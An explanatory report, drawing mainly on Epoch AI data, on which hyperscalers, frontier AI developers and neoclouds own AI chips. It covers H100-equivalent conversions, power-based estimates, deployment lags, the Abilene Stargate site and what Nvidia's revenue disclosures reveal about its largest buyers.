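# How much AI compute the large cloud companies, AI developers and neoclouds hold

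## What does it mean for a company to hold AI compute?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a computer does when it trains an AI model or runs a finished one. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, and a typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that publishes estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them.)

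One chip is of little use for a large model, so developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. "Compute" means their combined capacity, which is the number of chips weighted by each chip's speed. Leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more compute than they can buy, so it matters who has it.

This report covers three kinds of company. Hyperscalers are the largest US owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft, for example, buys very large numbers of AI chips, uses some for its own products and rents out others through its cloud business. Frontier developers, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, build the most capable AI models. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and the biggest is CoreWeave.

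These kinds of company overlap. Google is a hyperscaler that includes a frontier developer, Google DeepMind. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, is a frontier developer that bought most of its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

### Owned, rented, ordered, announced

If a newspaper reports that a company "has" 400,000 AI chips, the company may own them, rent them, or have ordered them for delivery next year. Or it may only have announced a site with enough electricity to run them.

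Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* aims to estimate which companies control AI chips, and Epoch AI warns against treating its estimates as a guide to any company's balance sheet. For example, outside investors co-own xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI credits all of its chips to xAI for simplicity. A company may also own a data centre outright but have pledged it as collateral for a loan. The estimates do strictly separate owning from renting, so chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. By this count OpenAI holds almost no compute, though it is one of the world's largest users of AI chips.

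Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, and Meta has rented from both Google and CoreWeave. Adding up the compute that each company has access to would therefore count many chips twice. A count by owner avoids this, which is the main reason to prefer it for questions about who holds what. A count by user is better for questions about who can train the next large model, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates this separately.

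Orders are weaker evidence than either, because they show only what a company wanted when it signed. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and other hyperscalers had placed orders worth $10 billion or more. Epoch AI notes that buyers later cancelled or delayed at least some of these orders after the racks overheated.

Announced power capacity is an even less direct measure of the chips a company has installed. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A campus lease does not determine who will buy the chips, which chips they will be or when they will arrive.

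### Whose GPUs are at Abilene?

The data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how several companies can call the same chips theirs. It is the first site of Stargate, the building programme that OpenAI launched with Oracle, SoftBank and others.

The buildings belong to investors. Crusoe (2025), a data-centre developer, announced a $15 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for eight of them. Oracle has leased the facility for 15 years, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times. Oracle also buys the chips, reportedly about 400,000 Nvidia GPUs for around $40 billion, and was to lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*. OpenAI then trains and runs its models on them. Microsoft may at one stage have stood between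 Oracle and OpenAI, to preserve its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to a report relayed by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said in the joint venture's announcement that Abilene would host "one of the largest clusters of GPUs in the world". Oracle and OpenAI each call the site their own. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* calls the campus "our Stargate I site". In an Oracle press release, OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele more accurately called it "our joint supercluster with Oracle".

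Crusoe and its partners own the buildings, Oracle owns the machines in them, and OpenAI decides what the machines work on. They are all being truthful, but crediting each company with the chips it talks about would count the same chips three times.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user, so a count of holdings should assign them to Oracle. An OpenAI spokesperson likewise told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Ownership also matters financially, because the owner still has the chips when a rental contract ends and can rent them to someone else. Magouyrk said that Oracle had renewed or resold its expiring GPU capacity at prices 20% above the old contracts, and most of those GPUs were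 at least four years old.

Magouyrk also mentioned a newer arrangement, "bring your own hardware", in which the customer supplies the chips. Oracle therefore does not necessarily own every GPU it "delivers" to a customer.

Abilene is also a good test of how far to trust reports of orders. Bloomberg's figure of 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026, cited in the Data Center Dynamics article, was far too low, since Oracle delivered about twice that number of GPUs to the site in a single quarter of 2026. The $40 billion in the Financial Times report looks too high for 400,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of such equipment at under $50,000 per GPU, or about $20 billion in all, and suspects that the larger sum covers a later expansion or things other than computers. The count of 400,000 has proved more accurate, but it was a plan when the report appeared in May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the last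 two buildings began operating only around the start of November 2026.

### Adding up unlike chips

Most large owners have several kinds of chip, and the fastest in wide use do about four times the work of the slowest. The number of chips is therefore a poor measure of how much compute an owner has. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), with each chip counted as a multiple of one Nvidia H100.

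The calculation is short. Take the highest number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second, according to its data sheet. ("8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip gets through them faster.) Divide by the H100's figure, which is 1,979 trillion, and multiply by the number of chips. Here is an invented fleet of 400,000 chips, with speeds from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and *AI Chip Owners*:

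| Chip | Number | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 100,000 | 2.53 | 253,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 66,000 |
| Whole fleet | 400,000 | | 649,000 |

The Trainium2 chips make up a quarter of this fleet by number and a tenth of it by compute.

Counting the chips can also go wrong. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, while its GB200 NVL72 server rack contains 72. Crusoe announced that each building at Abilene would hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". Read literally, that is 3.6 million GPUs per building. Epoch AI takes such phrases to mean 50,000 GPUs, which is surely right, since the power supply could not run anywhere near 3.6 million.

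Epoch AI's current ownership figures, which it introduced in April 2026, convert chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using 8-bit speed. Its older figures, from You and Owen (2024), *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, use 16-bit speed, so it is a mistake to join the two sets into a trend. The H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and a chip with the same ratio gets the same count under both methods. But a chip with half the H100's 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode counts as 0.5 H100e under the 2024 method and 0.25 under the current one, which compares the chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. A company that owned only such chips would appear to have lost half its compute even if its holdings had not changed. You and Owen also left out Amazon's Trainium chips and treated all Nvidia AI chips sold from 2023 onwards as H100s.

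A more basic limit of the H100-equivalent is that it measures only peak arithmetic. This makes it easy to calculate from a chip's data sheet, but it leaves out how much memory the chip has, how quickly it can read that memory and how well its software works. Epoch AI considers the conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck. They are less accurate for running finished models, and can be much less so. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two companies with equal H100-equivalents may therefore be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

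### From gigawatts to chips

Companies often disclose electrical power when they will not disclose chips. The two are related, but one has to know which power is meant.

A data center needs power for more than its AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Network switches and other shared machines raise the total by a further factor of 1.14, which gives the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply that by about 1.4, so the whole site needs 2.44 times the power its GPUs draw. Crusoe announced Abilene as a 1.2-gigawatt campus, while Epoch AI's database lists it at 824 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads account for most of the difference.

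Dividing a data center's IT power by the IT power per chip gives the number of chips. We can check this method at Abilene, where both the power and the number of GPUs are known. A GB200 server draws 1,833 watts per GPU, or about 2,090 watts with shared machines included. At that rate, 50,000 GPUs should need about 104 megawatts, and Crusoe's figure for one building was 103 megawatts.

The type of chip is usually a guess, and a gigawatt can power fleets with very different amounts of compute. On Epoch AI's figures for power and speed, one gigawatt of IT power would run about 690,000 H100s, 1.15 million Trainium2 chips (equivalent to about 750,000 H100s), or 480,000 GB200 GPUs (equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s). If the gigawatt is facility power, these numbers shrink by a factor of about 1.2 for a hyperscaler's efficient buildings and 1.4 for others. Converting power to compute gives an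 order of magnitude at best for a campus that will presumably be filled with chips not yet on sale, like the one OpenAI leased in August.

### Stock and flow

A company's stock of chips is everything it holds on a given day, and its flow is what it adds over a period, such as a quarter or a year. Reports often give one where the reader expects the other. The two are easy to confuse in Oracle's results of September 2026, because both figures were around 300,000 GPUs. Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers since the end of the previous quarter, which is a flow across all of Oracle's sites. He also said that Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at Abilene. At 50,000 GPUs each, those six buildings hold about 300,000 GPUs, which is a stock at one site. Of those, 131,000 had arrived in the latest quarter.

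Estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips in a particular year require the same care. They count only that year's purchases, so the biggest buyer is not necessarily the biggest holder.

A figure for a company's holdings goes out of date within a year because sales of AI compute are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues for long enough, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold will, at any given time, have been sold in the previous twelve months. A company that owned very little in 2023 can therefore be a large holder by 2026. Some of the compute sold is also not yet running. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use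 most AI compute* assumes.

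## How much AI compute does each large company own?

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Its chips were equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft came second, with about 30% less. The table shows each large owner's total on that date, in H100-equivalents.

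| Owner | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | roughly 2.8–4.3 million |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | roughly 2.0–3.1 million |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | roughly 0.8–1.3 million |
| Chinese companies together, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | – |
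| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.81–0.87 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 0.55–0.71 million |
| Tesla (September 2025, its own figure) | 0.12 million | – |
| All others | about 3 million | – |
| World | about 20 million | – |

A 90% range is one that Epoch AI gives a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The estimates and ranges for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's documentation of September 2026. The estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are also Epoch AI's, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The ranges for these three companies are only a rough guide, because they have the same proportions as Meta's. Amazon's and Oracle's ranges should probably be wider, because the evidence on both companies is weaker.

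The ownership dataset ends with the last quarter of 2025, and the owners have bought a lot more compute since then. Epoch AI used the dataset to calculate the five hyperscalers' joint share (71%) before the figures for early 2026 were final. Based on figures in a Voronoi chart, chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they shipped about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, and the world total has more than doubled.

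Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus sites that SpaceX acquired with xAI held about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, more than Oracle's total holding six months earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025, though some of the new TPUs may belong to Anthropic, which has begun to buy its own.

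### From sales to owners

Hardly any owner publishes a count of its chips, so Epoch AI starts with chip sales. It estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's reported revenue by chip prices reported by analysts and journalists. For the other main kinds of chip, it uses similar evidence from other suppliers and companies' own statements about volumes.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* then assigns the chips to owners, using a different procedure for each kind of chip. It assigns Nvidia chips to each hyperscaler according to its estimated share of Nvidia's revenue. It assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, since neither company is known to have delivered any to outside buyers by then. Chips from the Chinese company Huawei are assigned to Chinese companies as a group. For xAI and CoreWeave, Epoch AI starts with the company instead and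 estimates what is in its data centres.

The "Other" category covers the remaining compute, including that of dozens of neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research laboratories. It also includes much of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote but companies mostly own. Sovereign AI projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

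Because "Other" is a remainder, mistakes made elsewhere carry over into it. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not been subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from "Other", and so was counting many of them twice. This had made the world total about 1 million H100e, or 5%, too high, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Such an error makes Google's share look smaller, although it does not affect the estimate for Google itself.

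Epoch AI calculates the ranges by random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method. It does not know exactly how much compute Nvidia has sold or what fraction Microsoft bought, so it gives each quantity a spread of plausible values. A program repeatedly picks one value from each spread and multiplies them, recording thousands of results. The median result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the range.

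Epoch AI warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when one company is known to own more, because uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales affects all of its customers at once. For example, if Nvidia sold between 10 and 15 million H100e, and company A bought 20% of them and company B bought 16%, A's range would be 2 to 3 million and B's would be 1.6 to 2.4 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more than B whatever Nvidia's total is.

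A narrow range can also mislead, because it covers only the uncertainties included in the model. CoreWeave's range, the narrowest in the table, accounts for uncertainty about the mix of chips, how long they take to install and how much power they draw. But Epoch AI also assumes that the megawatts CoreWeave reports are IT power, and the range doesn't account for the chance that this is wrong.

### Which figures are firm?

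The estimates for xAI and CoreWeave are the firmest, because both companies have had to tell investors about their equipment. SpaceX has reported 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 110,000 in the first part of Colossus 2, which together come to 554,000 H100e. The main uncertainty is whether a second batch of 110,000 at Colossus 2 was running by the end of December 2025. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of it was, so xAI's range extends above the estimate but not below it. The estimate leaves out a smaller site in Atlanta and, apart from one delivery in autumn 2025, chips that xAI had received but not yet switched on, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

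Google's first place looks secure, although its exact total is less certain. About three-quarters of its compute is in TPUs, and most of the rest is in Nvidia chips. If Epoch AI has misjudged Nvidia's total sales, its estimates of Microsoft's holdings and Google's Nvidia chips are off in the same direction. Microsoft would be ahead only if Epoch AI had greatly overestimated Google's TPUs, underestimated Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales, or done some of both.

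The estimate for Microsoft is based mainly on Nvidia's sales, the part of the data Epoch AI is most confident in. Nvidia has disclosed how many chips of its two recent generations it has shipped, which can be used to check the estimated total. Microsoft's share of those chips is less certain, but several analysts agree that Microsoft was Nvidia's largest customer, and Microsoft's capital spending is consistent with their estimates.

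The order of Amazon and Meta is much less certain. Amazon's lead is less than 10%, and it depends on Trainium, the chip Epoch AI is least confident about. Amazon's capital spending is not much help as a check, because a large part of it goes to warehouses. The earlier point about shared uncertainty does not support the ranking here, because an error in the Trainium count would change Amazon's total but not Meta's.

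Meta's figure also has weaknesses. About a fifth of its compute is GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Epoch AI divides AMD's sales among buyers using one research firm's estimate for 2024, which it extends to 2025 with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI also leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft have designed for themselves. It says both companies make far fewer of these than Google and Amazon make of theirs. Meta has still deployed hundreds of thousands, and including them would narrow its gap with Amazon or perhaps close it.

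There is little evidence of how much compute Oracle owns. Only one research firm appears to have published an estimate of its Nvidia purchases, and that was for 2024. Epoch AI infers from Oracle's rapidly rising capital spending that it bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, which comes to just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months. The Abilene campus provides a rough check on this estimate, since it had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025, or about half of those purchases. That share seems about right for a company whose biggest customer was OpenAI but which also supplied other AI customers. However, this check would not reveal an error of 20 or 30%.

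Epoch AI gives only a combined total for Chinese companies. It includes about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips that these companies bought through official channels. Much of the rest is Huawei chips, assuming Huawei sold everything it made. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. That may be more Nvidia compute than legal importers brought in. Including the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese total to between 1.3 and 2.7 million H100e, or about 7–13% of the world's.

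A newer Epoch AI database uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, by this measure, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there. Location differs from ownership, since a Chinese company can own chips abroad and a foreign one can own chips in China. But 10% is close to what one would expect if the smuggling estimate is roughly right, which suggests that the "just over 5%" in Epoch AI's April announcement understates China's share.

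Tesla's figure of 120,000 H100-equivalents is the only one in the table that comes directly from the owner. Tesla gave it to investors as its AI training capacity at the end of September 2025, but did not explain how it converts its chips to H100-equivalents. The figure excludes the computers inside Tesla's cars, which do most of the computing for its driving software. Epoch AI's charts include Tesla in "Other", and the table lists it separately only because Tesla published a figure.

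Almost every row also leaves out older chips, because the sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chip designers, and includes chips that have broken down or gone out of service, because Epoch AI does not subtract them. Neither simplification matters much yet, because recent purchases are much larger than the old ones.

### From delivery to first use

Most of these estimates count chips that the maker has delivered, some of which may not be running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. The manufacturer must then build the chips into servers and ship them, and the final owner must install them in a data center with enough power and cooling.

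The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and when it starts running, and even a short lag makes a large difference. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The difference is large because sales grew quickly. More than a fifth of all the compute in the data was sold in the final three months of 2025, and a one-quarter lag removes all of it from the running total.

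Good evidence on the length of the lag is scarce. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it said installation took weeks. These figures cover only the last stage, after the equipment has reached CoreWeave. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value. On that assumption, about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 (90% range 2.6–4.6 million), as were about 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million (1.3–2.3 million).

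Some of the estimates include chips that were not yet running, which affects comparisons within the table. The estimate for xAI is based mainly on chips already running, while Google's includes chips still in transit or in storage. Google owned nine times as much compute as xAI but had only about six times as much running. CoreWeave is in between, as its estimate of 852,000 H100e includes about 70,000 that were probably waiting for a data centre to open.

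The lag also varies. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's GB200 racks delayed many installations by months, so an unusually large share of the chips sold at that time stood idle. Companies eventually stop buying chips they cannot install, so the strong sales of 2026 are some evidence that most of the chips from late 2025 were installed, though not of how quickly.

Applying a single typical lag to every chip can give the wrong total for chips in operation. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which a third of chips start work at once and the other two-thirds wait a year. The typical wait is then a year, and if every chip waited that long, only those sold by the end of 2024 would be running at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so that would be about 6.7 million H100e, a third of the total. The correct answer would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold in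 2025 would also be running. No one thinks the real spread is that wide, but while sales are growing, a uniform lag always makes the running total look too small.

### How well have earlier estimates held up?

The October 2024 estimate by You and Owen is old enough to check against later figures, but most of those also come from Epoch AI, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake common to both. According to Voronoi, the estimate put Google's compute in mid-2024 at 1.24 million H100e, Microsoft's at 660,000, Meta's at 400,000 and Amazon's at 290,000.

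The earlier estimate used a simpler version of the current method. Nvidia's data centre revenue over two and a half years was $111 billion, and Epoch AI attributed about $90 billion of that to AI chips, equivalent to about 3 million H100s at the prices of the time. Epoch AI then divided the chips among Nvidia's customers by their share of its revenue, and added Google's TPUs based on industry research.

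The Nvidia part of the estimate still looks accurate. Epoch AI now estimates that Meta owned about 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, and an increase from 400,000 in six months is plausible at the rate Meta was buying. The estimate also correctly ranked Google first and Microsoft second, an order that still held at the end of 2025.

Leaving AMD out of the 2024 method was a bigger mistake than its sales suggested. AMD's revenue from AI chips was only about 4% of Nvidia's, but it sold far more rated compute per dollar. Epoch AI now estimates that AMD's customers had about 544,000 H100e of its chips by the end of 2024, of which Meta owned some 220,000. The 2024 method would have missed all of Meta's AMD chips, which made up more than a quarter of its total compute.

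Omitting Amazon's Trainium chips was reasonable in October 2024, when Epoch AI found no public evidence of large-scale deployment. By early 2026, however, Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by its own count, equivalent to about 920,000 H100s. They make up more than a third of Amazon's estimated total compute, and without them Amazon would be well behind Meta.

Google's 2024 figure is harder to judge. Epoch AI's current method gives Google 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, only 10% more than the old estimate for the middle of that year. Such slow growth is hard to believe, because Google's holdings then grew almost fourfold in 2025. The growth looks slow partly because the old estimate used 16-bit speed, which favours older TPUs, and included TPUs from before 2023, which the current data leave out. The old estimate may also have been too high. The published figures do not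 show how much each cause contributes.

A separate forecast from late 2024 drew on much of the same evidence as Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The forecast put Google at 1 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, which fits the current estimate. For Meta, it used the company's own target of 600,000, so it also missed the AMD chips.

The forecast's predictions for 2025 were less accurate. Elon Musk had said xAI would have a cluster of 300,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, running by the summer. The forecast was 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year, which allowed for some exaggeration. SpaceX's later statements point to about 140,000, unless part of the second batch at Colossus 2 was already running. The forecast also assumed that Nvidia would supply a third of the compute Google added in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia supplied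 about 22%, because Google's TPU fleet had quadrupled in a year.

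## What do Nvidia's accounts reveal about its largest buyers?

Nvidia designed most of the world's AI compute, so estimating who owns AI chips largely means estimating who bought Nvidia's. The company does not disclose what each customer spends, but it publishes the revenue shares of a few unnamed customers, and its executives sometimes comment on how much the large cloud companies buy as a group. Since May 2026 it has also published a table splitting data-centre revenue between two groups of buyers. These figures measure different things, and the unnamed customers' shares are almost no help in working out who ends up with the chips.

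### Who is Customer A?

US-listed companies must disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of their revenue, but they do not have to name the customer. One customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $15 billion, in the quarter to July 2026, according to the company's quarterly filing. Over the half-year from February to July, three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue.

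The largest buyers' shares of sales had been higher a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Two mystery customers alone were responsible for nearly 40% of Nvidia’s quarterly revenue*, reported that "Customer A" and "Customer B" accounted for 23% and 16% of one quarter's sales. A credit analyst quoted in the article was reassured that these customers had plenty of cash and would spend heavily on data centres. That description would fit Microsoft or Meta, but the filing doesn't show that either was Customer A or B.

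Both were "direct customers", meaning they bought from Nvidia itself. Nvidia's direct customers include some cloud companies and AI developers, as well as distributors, system integrators and the manufacturers that build chips into servers. If Microsoft orders servers from a manufacturer, Nvidia counts the chips under the manufacturer's name and calls Microsoft an "indirect customer". Customer A could therefore be a server manufacturer such as Taiwan's Foxconn, and Microsoft's purchases could be spread over several direct customers.

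The figures for 2026 suggest that the percentages depend heavily on the route the chips take. Nvidia listed only one customer for the quarter to July, so at least two of the half-year's three largest must have fallen below 10% in that quarter. To average about 15% over the half-year, one of them must have taken roughly 20% or more in the previous quarter. Between those two quarters, sales to direct customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while sales to those based in the US fell slightly. Yet Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies, direct and indirect, grew by 13%. The most likely explanation is that more orders went through Taiwanese manufacturers. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's estimate that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers comes from end customers in the US and Europe.

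### "About half"

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has often told investors what share of data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. These remarks are more useful for estimating ownership. Epoch AI assumes that they include chips bought through server manufacturers. That is almost certainly right, because so much hardware is sold that way that direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

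However, the group of companies that buys this half has changed. For most of 2025 Nvidia referred to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta is not included because it did not rent out computers. For the quarter to January 2026 Nvidia referred to "hyperscalers" instead, which Kress said were the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers. That group must include Meta. If the first four companies bought half of Nvidia's data-centre products in mid-2025, the five with Meta bought about 60%. The "slightly over 50%" reported for all five in January 2026 was therefore a decline, although it sounds like an increase.

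### Nvidia's two groups of buyers

In May 2026 Nvidia began to publish the amount of data-centre revenue it receives from each of two customer groups. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defines the first, "Hyperscale", as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The second, "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", covers everyone else. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said the company wanted investors to understand its business better. Gizmodo read the change as an attempt to show them that Nvidia did not depend on a few giant customers.

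Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Hyperscale made up $60.1 billion (56%) of this and the other group $47.5 billion (44%), according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress attributed part of the second group's growth to hyperscalers that buy capacity from neoclouds on top of what they build themselves. A neocloud buys those chips, so a count by owner puts them in the second group, even though a hyperscaler may use all of them. Kress also said that non-hyperscale customers would represent roughly half of the data-centre business. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*, reported this as the current share, but the share that quarter was 45%.

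### The restatement of August 2026

Nvidia raised its figure for Hyperscale revenue in the quarter to January 2026 from $33.8 billion in the table it published in May 2026 to $42.2 billion in the one it published in August. This increased Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue for the quarter from 54% to 68%. Total data-centre revenue was $62.3 billion in both tables.

The difference arose because Nvidia had "reclassified a company" from AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model" and adjusted the earlier quarters to match, according to a note under the August table. Nvidia did not name the company, but because it moved only one, subtracting the May figures from the August ones gives that company's purchases in each quarter, which Nvidia would not normally disclose.

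| Quarter to | Nvidia's remark for that quarter | Hyperscale share, May table | Hyperscale share, August table | Purchases by the company that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | – | 47% | 48% | $0.2 billion |
| July 2024 | cloud providers roughly 45% | 40% | 51% | $2.8 billion |
| October 2024 | – | 44% | 51% | $2.2 billion |
| January 2025 | large cloud providers about 50% | 54% | 56% | $0.9 billion |
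| April 2025 | large cloud providers just under 50% | 45% | 57% | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | large cloud providers about 50% | 58% | 59% | $0.3 billion |
| October 2025 | – | 59% | 69% | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | hyperscalers slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | Hyperscale about 50% | 50% | 57% | $5.2 billion |

(A dash means that Epoch AI lists no remark for the quarter. The shares are percentages of data-centre revenue.)

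The company that moved was probably SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management concluded this soon after the August results, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth*. He argued, according to Webull, that SpaceX belongs with Meta and Amazon because it plans to bring eight gigawatts of capacity online in 2027. SpaceX also fits the description of a "change in their business model". xAI built its data centres to train its own models, and SpaceX now also hosts computing for Google and Anthropic, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*.

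The purchases also point to SpaceX. They come in bursts, as expected of a company that fills one or two huge sites at a time, and they totaled $11.1 billion by July 2025. If that paid for the 340,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2, the average price was about $33,000 per GPU, which is reasonable for a mix of H100s and newer chips.

Munster estimated that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July 2026 and about 3% in the quarter before, but the company that moved accounted for just over 6% in that earlier quarter. Either Munster's 3% is too low or the company is not SpaceX. The first seems much more likely, since it is hard to think of another company with this buying pattern and a new business model.

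### Does the restatement upset Epoch AI's estimates?

Epoch AI's ownership estimates assume that the five hyperscalers accounted for 53% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI chose this number to fit the remark about "slightly over 50%", before Nvidia had published either table. At first sight, the restated figure of 68% suggests that 53% was much too low.

The 68% figure does not contradict the 53% estimate for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, provided that the company Nvidia reclassified is not one of those five. The 54% in the May table is the better comparison. Oracle is the only one of the five that Nvidia could plausibly have counted as an "AI cloud" before August. But the reclassified company spent just $0.3 billion in the quarter to July 2025, when Oracle was equipping Abilene, which suggests that it is not Oracle. Using 68% as the five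 companies' share would overstate their purchases by about $9 billion in a single quarter.

The restatement matters more for xAI. Epoch AI's figure of 554,000 H100e for the end of 2025 is based on data-centre capacity rather than sales. If SpaceX is the company that moved, it spent a further $13.2 billion between August 2025 and January 2026. At $50,000 per GPU, that would buy about 264,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 670,000 H100e. Some of these may have been among the 340,000 already counted, and others will have reached Memphis only in 2026. Even so, xAI may have owned up to twice as much compute at the end of 2025 as Epoch AI's figure suggests, with much of it not yet switched on. This would fit Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 million H100e at the Colossus sites by mid-2026. The world total would not change, because the extra chips would move from "Other" to xAI.

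Judging by the tables, Epoch AI's estimates of the hyperscalers' shares for 2025 as a whole are probably a little too high on average. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers bought over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre products that year, and its rounded shares for most of the year add up to about 60%. In the May table, Hyperscale made up 54.5% of revenue in the four quarters to January 2026.

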